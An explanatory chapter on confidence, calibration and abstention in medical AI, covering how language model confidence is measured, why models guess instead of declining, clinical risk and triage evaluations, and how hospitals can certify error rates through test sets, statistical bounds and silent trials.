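The X-ray classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the number of possible answers is practically unlimited. Suppose the classifier's maker also sells an assistant that answers doctors' questions. Premise 1 means that the assistant's confidence in its written answers matches how often they are right. Premise 2 means that it writes "I don't know", hedges or refers the doctor to someone else when a question goes beyond its training. Before testing either premise, a tester has to decide what counts as confidence and what counts as declining to answer.

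### Three ways to read confidence

A language model gives a probability to every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. But the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, a three-token answer gets 73% and a 20-token answer gets 12%, even if both name the same drug. Averaging over the tokens removes most of this effect, but the average still measures how predictable the wording is, and a false sentence can be very predictable.

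Agreement among repeated answers avoids the problem of wording. The tester asks the same question several times with some randomness switched on, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups,

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Ten answers that split 7, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 0.80, and ten identical answers have an entropy of zero. Researchers call this measure semantic entropy. It costs ten runs per question, and like an ensemble whose members share an error, a model that repeats the same mistake ten times looks certain.

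The tester can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, either with the answer or in a second step that shows the model its own answer. This works for products that hide their token probabilities. But the model generates the number as text, so the number depends on what training rewarded.

ECE, the Brier score and failure-detection AUROC work as they do for a classifier once each answer has a confidence and a grade of right or wrong. Declined questions have to be counted separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model that answers 60 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 30, has a rate of 10 in 40, or 25%.

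### Confidence on clinical questions

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) compared these methods on 1,810 exam questions from eleven clinical specialties. Ten open models wrote full answers that included the letter of a multiple-choice option, which made grading possible. Semantic entropy did best overall. For two models that write out their reasoning, Testoni and Calixto also tried a signal that takes less compute. They fitted a regression that predicted correctness from the number of tokens, self-posed questions and uses of "Wait" in the reasoning.

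| Source of confidence | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-70B | ECE, s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.66 | 0.74 | 16.8 points | 15.9 points |
| Counts from the reasoning | 0.79 | 0.77 | 1.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.86 | 5.1 points | 6.5 points |

The regression has the lowest ECE, but Testoni and Calixto gave it an advantage by fitting it on 40% of the questions and testing it on the rest. Its result therefore shows calibration on familiar inputs, and a hospital's own questions might be less familiar.

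Averages also hid large differences between subjects. DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 93% of clinical psychology questions correctly but only 31% of those on speech-language pathology, where guessing would score 25%. All ten models scored between 27% and 35% on that specialty, so errors in the answer key may partly explain the low scores. In a separate test with conformal sets, Llama-3.1-70B reached 85.5% coverage against a 90% target and fell short in every specialty and question type. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8% with the same method.

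A model could have good discrimination without answering accurately. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUROC although it was among the least accurate and worst calibrated. All the models tested are well behind current ones, and exam questions are tidier than real consultations, so the study is more useful for deciding how to test models than for deciding which one to buy.

### Where "I don't know" comes from

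#### Pretraining and the pressure to guess

Developers first train a language model to imitate a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. They compare writing an answer with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, when half are valid and half are random errors. A model can do the sorting by accepting any statement whose probability exceeds a threshold. Its rate of written errors then satisfies

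$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $V$ is the set of valid responses, $E$ is the set of plausible wrong ones, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities at the threshold are from the frequencies in the text.

Suppose a model is asked for a birthday that does not appear in its training text, and that people in that text always answer such questions with a date. There are 364 wrong dates, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. The model can sort right dates from wrong ones no better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is about one half. If $\delta$ is small, the error rate must be close to 100%. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

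This complicates premise 1. A model with no information about the birthday can be perfectly calibrated by giving each date a probability of 1 in 365, but it then states one date as fact. Its uncertainty is in the token probabilities, which the user can't see.

Later training could teach the model to express that doubt, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, declining never scores higher than guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose telling the model a confidence target $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. As in the abstention rule that Kompa and colleagues describe, the model should then answer only above a threshold, here a confidence of $t$. With a target of 90%, the deduction is nine points.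 Answering at 80% confidence would lose a point on average, so the model should decline.

Some newer models decline to answer far more often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
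| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The older o4-mini would rank first on accuracy. If each mistake lost a point, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4. The newer model is much safer, but more than half of the answers it gives are still wrong.

#### The examples used in fine-tuning

Developers can also teach a model to decline through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen questions and responses. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that the result depends on which questions are paired with the response "I don't know". When a fine-tuning question lies outside what the model learned in pretraining, the model can't easily learn to connect it to its answer. It can still lower its training loss by learning what kind of response usually follows such questions, and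 it falls back on that response later.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and called a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model did badly on it. In one experiment, the fine-tuning questions were multiple choice. The right answers were spread evenly over A to D for familiar questions but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On new questions, the fine-tuned model moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

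A second experiment used trivia questions and compared three sets of fine-tuning labels:

- With true answers everywhere, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly declined.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels scattered at random, it declined at about the same rate whether or not a question was familiar.

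An assistant that often declines is therefore not necessarily declining in the right places.

Rewards had a similar effect. In both versions of a multiple-choice task, a right answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so guessing among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining scored −3, and declined when declining scored 0. Like the earlier image network that learned to abstain, it drifted towards whichever default its training penalised least. But the new questions in these experiments came from the same collections as the fine-tuning questions, so the result doesn't show that the default would hold on other subjects.

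#### A pathway that a familiar name can switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, decline to answer. They traced features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. One group of features promotes responses such as "I apologize, but I cannot find…" and is active by default whenever a user asks something. Features that respond to well-known people and topics suppress this group.

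The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because nothing suppressed its default of declining to answer. Michael Jordan's name did suppress that default, and the model answered "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues switched on the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The same pathway can fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known" features, although the model had no reliable answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

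This evidence is causal, but it covers only a few prompts. The method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts tried, the interventions had to be strong, and turning on the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. Even so, the evidence suggests a specific hazard. If a doctor asks about a common drug in a rare situation, such as its dose for a newborn with liver failure, the familiar drug name could help suppress an "I don't know" when that is the right answer.

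*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist, so any confident description must be false. Its results closely match how models behave on rare real concepts, which makes it an easy way to test whether a model declines to answer about unfamiliar names. It would probably miss errors like the Karpathy one, so a tester also needs questions that combine a well-known name with a detail nobody has published.

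### Clinical risk scores and health chatbots

#### CURA

Some medical language models read a patient's notes and output only a risk estimate, so the maker's argument applies to them in its ordinary form. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained such models on hospital discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a large US database. One task was to predict death within seven days of discharge, which happened after 0.88% of about 323,000 stays.

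CURA adds two terms to the training loss. One penalizes a confident prediction in proportion to how wrong it was. The other pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the death rate among the 200 patients with the most similar notes, most strongly where outcomes in that group are mixed. On seven-day mortality, using the BioGPT model, AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.892 and the Brier score fell from 0.032 to 0.015. Ensembles and dropout averaging barely changed either figure.

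Halving the Brier score is a smaller gain in calibration than it sounds, because a model that gave every patient the 0.88% base rate would score about 0.009. CURA's Brier scores are worse than those from always predicting the base rate on all five of the BioGPT tasks, probably because Wang and colleagues gave rare outcomes extra weight in training, as in the reweighted version of MedFuse. CURA's probabilities would therefore need recalibration before anyone compared them with a decision threshold.

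Wang and colleagues also used a measure more relevant to hospitals. They let the model automatically handle the patients with the most certain predictions and counted the deaths it missed per 1,000 of those patients. CURA missed fewer than the other methods across most of the range. Predicting that every patient will survive would miss only about nine deaths per 1,000, so any such count will look small, and a buyer should compare a model's count with that baseline.

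Their other safety measure, the false reassurance rate, is the share of patients with the bad outcome to whom the model gave both a low risk and a low uncertainty. CURA had the lowest rate on four of the five tasks. At the main setting, the definition covers predicted risks below about 1.3%, so a model that predicted the base rate of 0.88% for everyone would falsely reassure every patient who died. Raising every predicted risk to 2% would give a perfect score because the model would reassure nobody, so the rate means little without the number of patients the model cleared.

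The data came from a single center and from past records, so they don't show what staff would do with these scores.

#### ChatGPT Health

For a chatbot that advises the public, the neutral answer is often a referral. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published an evaluation of its safety in February, the first independent one according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers gave each case to the chatbot under 16 conditions, collecting 960 responses. Three doctors independently decided how urgently each patient needed care.

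AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health did well on cases of middling urgency but rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. According to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, it handled textbook emergencies such as stroke correctly but sent patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure for evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. Medical Economics reports that it sometimes mentioned the warning signs in its explanation and still advised waiting.

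Advice to see a doctor within two days is a cautious default for a patient with a mild rash, but for a patient in ketoacidosis it has the same effect as wrongly reading an X-ray as normal. Part of the pattern comes from the rating scale, since an emergency can only be rated too low and a non-urgent case only too high, but the missed emergencies are just as dangerous. The study used written cases and an early version of the product. It did not measure confidence, so it can't show whether a confidence threshold would have caught the errors.

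### Taking calibration to new questions

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state their confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The target for the first number is the model's success rate on the problem, such as 75% if it solves the problem in six of eight attempts. The target for the second is 100% if that attempt's answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. The reward for each number is 1 minus the squared distance from its target, and a right answer earns a separate reward.

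The training used only mathematics problems with numerical answers. Finlay and colleagues then tested the models on new problems of the same kind and on three other sets of questions. The table gives results for the smaller model, which has seven billion parameters, based on the confidence it stated after answering.

| Questions | Right answers | ECE before training | ECE after training | AUROC after training |
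|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (familiar) | 78% | 20.8 points | 2.8 points | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 63% | 27.6 points | 8.2 points | 0.81 |
| GPQA, difficult science | 38% | 41.9 points | 9.3 points | 0.59 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 5% | 72.0 points | 29.6 points | 0.67 |

The improvement carried over to subjects outside the training, which is a better result than temperature scaling usually gives. But a buyer who saw only the 2.8 would badly misjudge the model on SimpleQA, where its average confidence was probably around 35% and its accuracy was 5%. On GPQA, its confidence is roughly right on average but hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The result on familiar problems also looks slightly better than it should, because Finlay and colleagues used the same mathematics problems to choose which saved version of the model to report.

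A control run provides some of the experimental evidence missing from Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading. When training rewarded only right answers, the model's accuracy on mathematics rose by three points, but its failure-detection AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, its ECE rose from 42 to 61 points.

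### Removing the evidence and keeping the question

Testing a model on new questions changes both the subject and the difficulty, so a change in its confidence is hard to interpret. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, changed only the evidence the model saw. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the same 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos twice, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with six.

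| | Up to 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 83.2% | 80.4% |
| Error rate with no threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Error rate at that threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

When the model lost two-thirds of the frames, its confidence fell by about three points, which was nearly right because its error rate rose by only about four. Ortiz concludes from the small drop that confidence doesn't track the available evidence, but the six remaining frames are often enough to answer the question. The threshold also worked, since the model answered fewer questions and made mistakes on those at the same rate as before. In Ortiz's main example, the model wrongly answers a question about two dogs with 70% confidence after losing the frames, which is just low enough for the threshold to block the answer.

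Token probabilities are better evidence for the conclusion. In a separate run that recorded them, accuracy fell from 82.4% with all the frames to 77.3% with six frames from the first half of the video, while the average probability of the chosen option fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%. A stricter test would remove the information the answer depends on. For the hospital's assistant, a tester could delete the kidney results from a patient's record and ask for a dose that depends on them. The assistant should then ask for the results, and any confident dose would be a failure.

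### The newest models

Models have become better at declining to answer since the studies of 2024 and 2025. AA-Omniscience also has an index that penalizes wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, reported a top score of 33 in spring 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In its more recent results, Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 54. The company revised the benchmark in between, which may explain part of the rise.

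Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its index score of 46 is not the highest. The original index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. If the revised version does the same, Fable 5.1 was wrong on 22% of the questions and declined about 10%, so it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

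*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103. On questions that nobody could know the answer to, strong models defaulted to 25% confidence, even though their guesses were right more often than that. This is close to the behavior described in premise 2, though the models were too cautious.

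Other tests from 2026 show that calibration varies greatly between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly every answer but was right about 82% of the time. With buried evidence, 22 of its 118 answers at 90% confidence or higher were wrong, as were four of the five below 90%. A hospital that reviewed only answers below 90% would have checked five answers and missed 22 of the 26 errors.

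## Designing the tests before use: cases, sample sizes and trials

A hospital needs to find confident errors like these before patients depend on the model. To do that, it has to decide in advance what counts as a failure and how many cases would reveal one. The work has six steps:

1. Fix the intended use, the action that follows each output, and the tolerable rate of harmful silent failures.
2. Build a separate test set for each kind of shift, and never tune the model on any of them.
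3. Report the results for each set separately.
4. Freeze the threshold, then certify the error rate on fresh cases.
5. Run the model silently on live cases.
6. Test it prospectively with the people who will use it.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a similar order, ending with a randomized trial and continued surveillance.

### Fixing the use and the tolerable harm

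Suppose the hospital wants the chest X-ray classifier to report normal images without a radiologist, as ChestLink does. The hospital specifies that the classifier will read X-rays of adult outpatients. The software will clear an image when confidence in "normal" passes the threshold, and a radiologist will read the rest. A harmful silent failure is then an abnormal image that the software clears.

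The hospital should set two limits on these failures, one on the share of cleared images that are abnormal and one on the share of abnormal images that are cleared, because either can be the stricter one. Suppose 500 of 10,000 images are abnormal and the software clears 5,000. A limit of 1% of cleared images allows 50 misses, or 10% of the abnormal images, while a limit of 5% of abnormal images allows only 25. In an emergency department where 4,000 of 10,000 images are abnormal and the software clears 3,000, the 1% limit is stricter, allowing 30 misses instead of 200.

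Software that clears nothing would satisfy both limits, so the hospital also needs a minimum coverage, such as 30% of all images. These numbers are illustrative. A real hospital could start from its own radiologists' miss rate for the same abnormalities.

### Building the test sets

Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, separate familiar from unfamiliar cases with a simple method, splitting each data set by an attribute such as age or breed. They trained one classifier to recognize gender from the faces of people aged 18 to 59 and tested it on younger and older people. They trained another on 20 dog breeds and nine cat breeds and tested it on five other dog breeds and three other cat breeds. They kept the unfamiliar images out of pretraining, training and the choice of settings. The gender classifier was 12 times as likely to be wrong at 99% confidence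 on unfamiliar ages as on familiar ones.

The equivalent for the X-ray classifier is to hold out a whole hospital, a model of X-ray machine, the most recent months and several diseases. A random split would put images from the same machine in both the training and test sets, so it could not reveal whether the classifier depends on that machine. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, also advise testers to keep all of a patient's images on one side of the split and to apply the developers' image processing unchanged. They report that AUROC commonly falls by 0.05 to 0.10 when a model moves to another center.

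To hold out a disease, testers need the maker to train a separate version of the model without it. The product on sale may have learned that disease, so the result only estimates how the product would handle the next disease that is new to it. One disease is too few because results can vary widely between categories. Su and colleagues' network correctly classified 96% of new dogs but only 5% of new big cats.

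Even choosing between finished versions of a model counts as tuning on the test set. Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true error rate of 5%. On 200 images, each makes ten errors on average, but the best of the ten will typically make only five or six by chance. A maker who keeps that version and reports its result on the same test will advertise an error rate of just under 3%.

### Reporting each set by itself

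For each set, the tester should report the number of images, accuracy, average confidence, coverage and the number of harmful silent failures. Li and Hoiem add a measure called E99, the error rate among answers with at least 99% confidence, which should be below 1% for a calibrated model.

Accuracy can hide silent failures even within one test set. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a classifier on images of the digestive tract whose resolution differed from the training images. When the classifier answered only the quarter of cases it was most certain about, its accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2%. But in those cases it recognized only 61.1% of abnormal images (its sensitivity), compared with 98.5% of normal ones (its specificity).

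These three figures imply that about 356 of every 1,000 answered cases were abnormal, and that the model called 138 of them normal. It called only about ten normal cases abnormal. About 18% of its confident "normal" answers were therefore wrong, although the paper concludes that abstention reliably sorts out the confidently normal cases. A hospital that cleared those patients automatically would miss many abnormalities.

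### Freezing the threshold and certifying the error rate

Test results always contain some luck, so the hospital needs an upper limit on the true error rate. The calculation is easiest when the model makes no errors at all. If its true error rate were $\alpha$, the chance of $n$ right answers in a row would be $(1-\alpha)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\alpha$, the tester needs enough cases to push that chance down to 5%:

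$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For a limit of 1%, this takes 299 cases. For 0.1%, it takes 2,995.

Only cases that could count as failures contribute to $n$. If the limit applies to abnormal images and 5% of images are abnormal, the tester needs about 5,980 consecutive images to obtain 299 abnormal ones. For a disease that appears in one image in 1,000, the tester would need about 299,000. Collecting abnormal images from archives saves effort, but the tester can't use such a collection to estimate what share of cleared images are abnormal, because that depends on the real prevalence.

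When the model makes some errors, statisticians use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. After $E$ errors in $n$ cases, the upper bound is the rate $u$ at which seeing $E$ or fewer errors would have only a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{E} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The X-ray classifier made 35 mistakes in the 500 answers with confidence above 0.9. Its observed error rate on those answers is 7%, and the upper bound is about 9.2%, which would satisfy a limit of 10% but not one of 8%.

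#### Giving a good model a fair chance

A test can also fail a model whose true error rate is below the limit. With 299 cases, a single error is enough to fail a test for a 1% limit, and a model with a true error rate of 0.5% will make at least one error 78% of the time. A larger test can allow some errors and still show that the error rate is below 1%.

| Errors allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.2% |
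|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 93% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 82% | Over 99% |

The tester must choose a row before looking at the results. Suppose a maker plans for 299 cases, sees one error and then extends the test to 473. A model with a true error rate of exactly 1% then gets two opportunities to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it more.

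The tester also needs to plan in advance how to choose the threshold. If the tester tries 20 thresholds on the certification cases and keeps the best, the bound no longer holds. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, describe a valid way to try several. The tester fixes a list of thresholds in advance, starts with the strictest, moves down the list until one fails, and uses the last one that passed.

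#### Certifying many groups

Priye and colleagues also calculated how many cases a hospital or company would need to certify several groups separately, such as patient subgroups or types of request. Their target is a precision of 90%, meaning at least 90% of the answers the model gives are right. They allow a 5% chance that at least one group is falsely certified and divide it equally between the groups, so with fifty groups, each must pass at the 0.1% level.

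For a single group, 179 answered cases are enough to give a model with a true error rate of 5% an 80% chance of passing. It passes if it makes 11 errors or fewer. The requirement grows slowly with the number of groups:

| Groups | True error rate | Answered cases per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
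| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

As the last row shows, a test needs far more cases when the model is only slightly better than the target. The number of cases grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so telling 9% from 10% takes much more data than telling 5% from 10%. The table counts only answered cases, so a model that abstains on half its inputs needs twice as many inputs.

A hospital could reduce the number of test cases it needs by merging groups, but that can hide the group it most needs to check. Priye and colleagues warn against merging groups that matter for fairness or have a legal definition. When a group has too few cases to certify the model for it, it is safer to send that group's cases to a person.

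They also applied the method to skin lesions, using a network that identified seven kinds of lesion with 86% accuracy. At a target precision of 80%, they could certify the network on all the images as a single group. At 90%, they could certify it on only 52% of the images, and using separate certificates for each predicted kind of lesion lowered this to 46%. A precision of 90% still allows up to one wrong answer in ten. A hospital that demanded 99% would have to send many more lesions to a dermatologist.

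The correction for several groups is necessary when the model will be deployed for each group it passes on, regardless of the other results. A hospital that will deploy the classifier only if it passes every test set can test each set at the ordinary 5% level, because a model that is unsafe on one set has at most a 5% chance of passing it. But this rule makes a good model more likely to be rejected. If it has an 81% chance of passing each of five sets and the results are independent, it will pass all five only about 35% of the time.

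Five sets of 410 abnormal images each would be enough to test whether the software stays within the limit of clearing 5% of abnormal images. The software passes a set if it clears 13 or fewer of the 410. If its true rate is 2%, it has about a 96% chance of passing each set and an 82% chance of passing all five.

#### Why the bound stops at the population sampled

The binomial formula assumes that each case is an independent draw from one population with a fixed error rate. Ten X-rays of one patient provide less information than one X-ray each of ten patients, so a tester who counts one patient's X-rays as ten cases will get an upper bound on the error rate that is too low.

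The error rate also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the model is wrong on 0.5% of its answers about familiar diseases and 20% of its answers about a new one. If 2% of the answers concern the new disease, the overall rate is

$$0.98 \times 0.5\% + 0.02 \times 20\% = 0.89\%,$$

which is within the 1% limit. If that share rises to 5%, the rate becomes about 1.5%, although the model and threshold are the same as before.

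Priye and colleagues measured this effect on models that route users' requests to the right function of a virtual assistant. They set the threshold to give 90% precision on data where about 6% of requests were outside what the assistant could handle. When they raised that share to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%.

Reweighting the certification cases to match the known change in the mix brought precision back up to 93.5%, but the model answered only 45.5% of requests. When the change had to be estimated, the model answered 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, short of the target.

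A harder test turned some of the confident right answers into errors without changing the requests, as could happen when a hospital revises its definition of "abnormal". Reweighting can't help, since the inputs look the same. With a 5% change, certifying again on newly labeled cases restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage. With a 10% change, no threshold passed.

A monitor that checked a sample of live cases detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes. The hospital would usually have acted on many wrong answers before an alarm sounded, so monitoring can't replace testing the model on likely shifts before use.

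### Correcting for missing outcomes

The calculations so far assume that the tester knows the right answer for every case. But often the hospital learns the answer only for patients whom doctors chose to examine further. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it can make an unsafe model look safe.

Suppose the software cleared 10,000 patients in an earlier trial, and doctors later ordered CT scans for those who worried them.

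| Patients | Cleared | Given a CT scan | Disease found | Disease actually missed by the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 8,000 | 800 | 4 | 40 |
| Higher risk | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80 | 100 |

The true rate of missed disease is 140 in 10,000, or 1.4%. If the tester assumes that everyone without a scan was healthy, the rate appears to be 0.84%, and the software seems to meet the 1% limit. If the tester counts only patients with scans, the rate appears to be 3.5%.

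Weighting each scanned patient by the inverse of the chance of a scan corrects both mistakes. A lower-risk patient had a 10% chance of a scan and counts ten times, while a higher-risk patient had an 80% chance and counts 1.25 times. The total is then $4 \times 10 + 80 \times 1.25 = 140$, as it should be. But the four lower-risk patients now account for 40 of the 140, so one more or one fewer would change the result noticeably.

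A new hospital adds another complication if it has a different mix of patients. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine the two corrections:

$$\text{error at the new hospital} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(X)}{p_{\text{old}}(X)} \cdot \frac{D}{\pi(X)} \cdot L\right]$$

Here $X$ is a patient's recorded data, $D$ is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 otherwise, $\pi(X)$ is the chance that it is known, and $L$ is the size of the model's error. The ratio at the front gives more weight to the kinds of patients who are more common at the new hospital. If half of that hospital's cleared patients were at higher risk, the rate of missed disease in the example would be 2.75%, nearly twice the rate at the old hospital.

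Ulichney and Coston's full method adds a prediction of the error for each patient, which makes it less sensitive to badly estimated weights. They tested it on US intensive-care records, taking a model trained at one hospital and estimating its error at three others with different patients. When they simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true error, their method had the least bias at all three. Methods that corrected only for missing outcomes or only for the change of hospital could give estimates far from the true error.

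They then used real laboratory results, which exist only when a doctor ordered the test. For a marker of heart failure, the uncorrected error figure from the old hospital was significantly lower than their estimate at two of the three new hospitals. Nobody knows the true error here, so the comparison shows that the choice of method matters but not which estimate is right.

The correction also depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. The records must contain everything that influenced both the decision to test and the outcome. If doctors order scans for patients who look unwell and nobody records that impression, the weights will be wrong. In Ulichney and Coston's simulations, every method became biased when such a hidden factor was strong. The correction also assumes that the records relate to the outcome in the same way at both hospitals.

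A hospital can avoid much of this uncertainty by planning to pick cleared images at random and have a panel read them all. Doctors' suspicions then no longer determine which outcomes it learns. Later diagnoses can reveal what the panel missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's mammography system in the UK, followed women for 39 months after screening, so it could count cancers that the original radiologists had overlooked. The system had flagged 25% of the cancers that appeared between screenings.

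### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases while staff work as usual and never see its output, so its mistakes can't harm anyone. The trial can reveal problems in the hospital's equipment and software that testing on stored images would miss.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report a severe failure of their model, which used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On held-out images from the original data, it had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. They then ran it silently at their hospital from August to December 2020, on 523 kidneys. AUROC fell to 0.50, and specificity fell to zero because the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

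The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, AUROC rose to about 0.85.

The silent cases were no longer an independent test once the team had used them to fix the model. Kwong and colleagues added them to the training data and ran a second silent trial on 711 other kidneys. The version that also used age and kidney side reached an AUROC of 0.91, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. A hospital should plan for a second trial from the start.

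The UK evaluation of Google's system revealed a milder problem. The system had done well on 115,973 stored mammograms, but when the researchers ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect care, they found a shift that required a new threshold. Any change of threshold also invalidates the old certificate, so the hospital has to repeat step 4 on fresh cases.

If the model can abstain, the trial should also count abstentions each day, since many may fall on the same day. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends recording how often the model is used on patients its training data do not cover. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* also recommends stress tests, such as running the model on images with severe metal artifacts, before anyone uses the output.

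*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for conducting silent trials. Because staff never see the model's output in a silent trial, it can't show how they would respond to that output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial also can't directly establish a reduction in workload.

### Testing with the people who will use it

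COMPOSER, a model that warns of sepsis, is one of the few deferring systems whose effect on patient outcomes researchers have studied. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. COMPOSER compares each patient's data with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*). If the data resemble neither group closely enough, the model labels the case "indeterminate" instead of giving a risk.

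On records from two US health systems, COMPOSER labeled roughly 20% of the time windows from non-septic patients indeterminate, and 8% of those from septic patients. This helped cut false alarms by 77% to 85% compared with simpler models. COMPOSER reassesses each patient every hour, so one indeterminate result need not mean a missed diagnosis. In the typical test group, only about 1% of septic patients had indeterminate results throughout the period when a warning would have been useful.

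Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. This again concerns premise 3. If neither result triggers an alert, an indeterminate result has the same immediate effect as "no sepsis". *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version that uses a language model to check for sepsis and conditions that resemble it when the risk score is uncertain.

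*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the introduction of COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, in two San Diego emergency departments. Physicians first reviewed its output in a silent trial, and the team adjusted the model in response. Nurses began receiving its alerts in December 2022, about 235 a month in total. For more than half of the alerts, the nurse chose to notify a doctor immediately.

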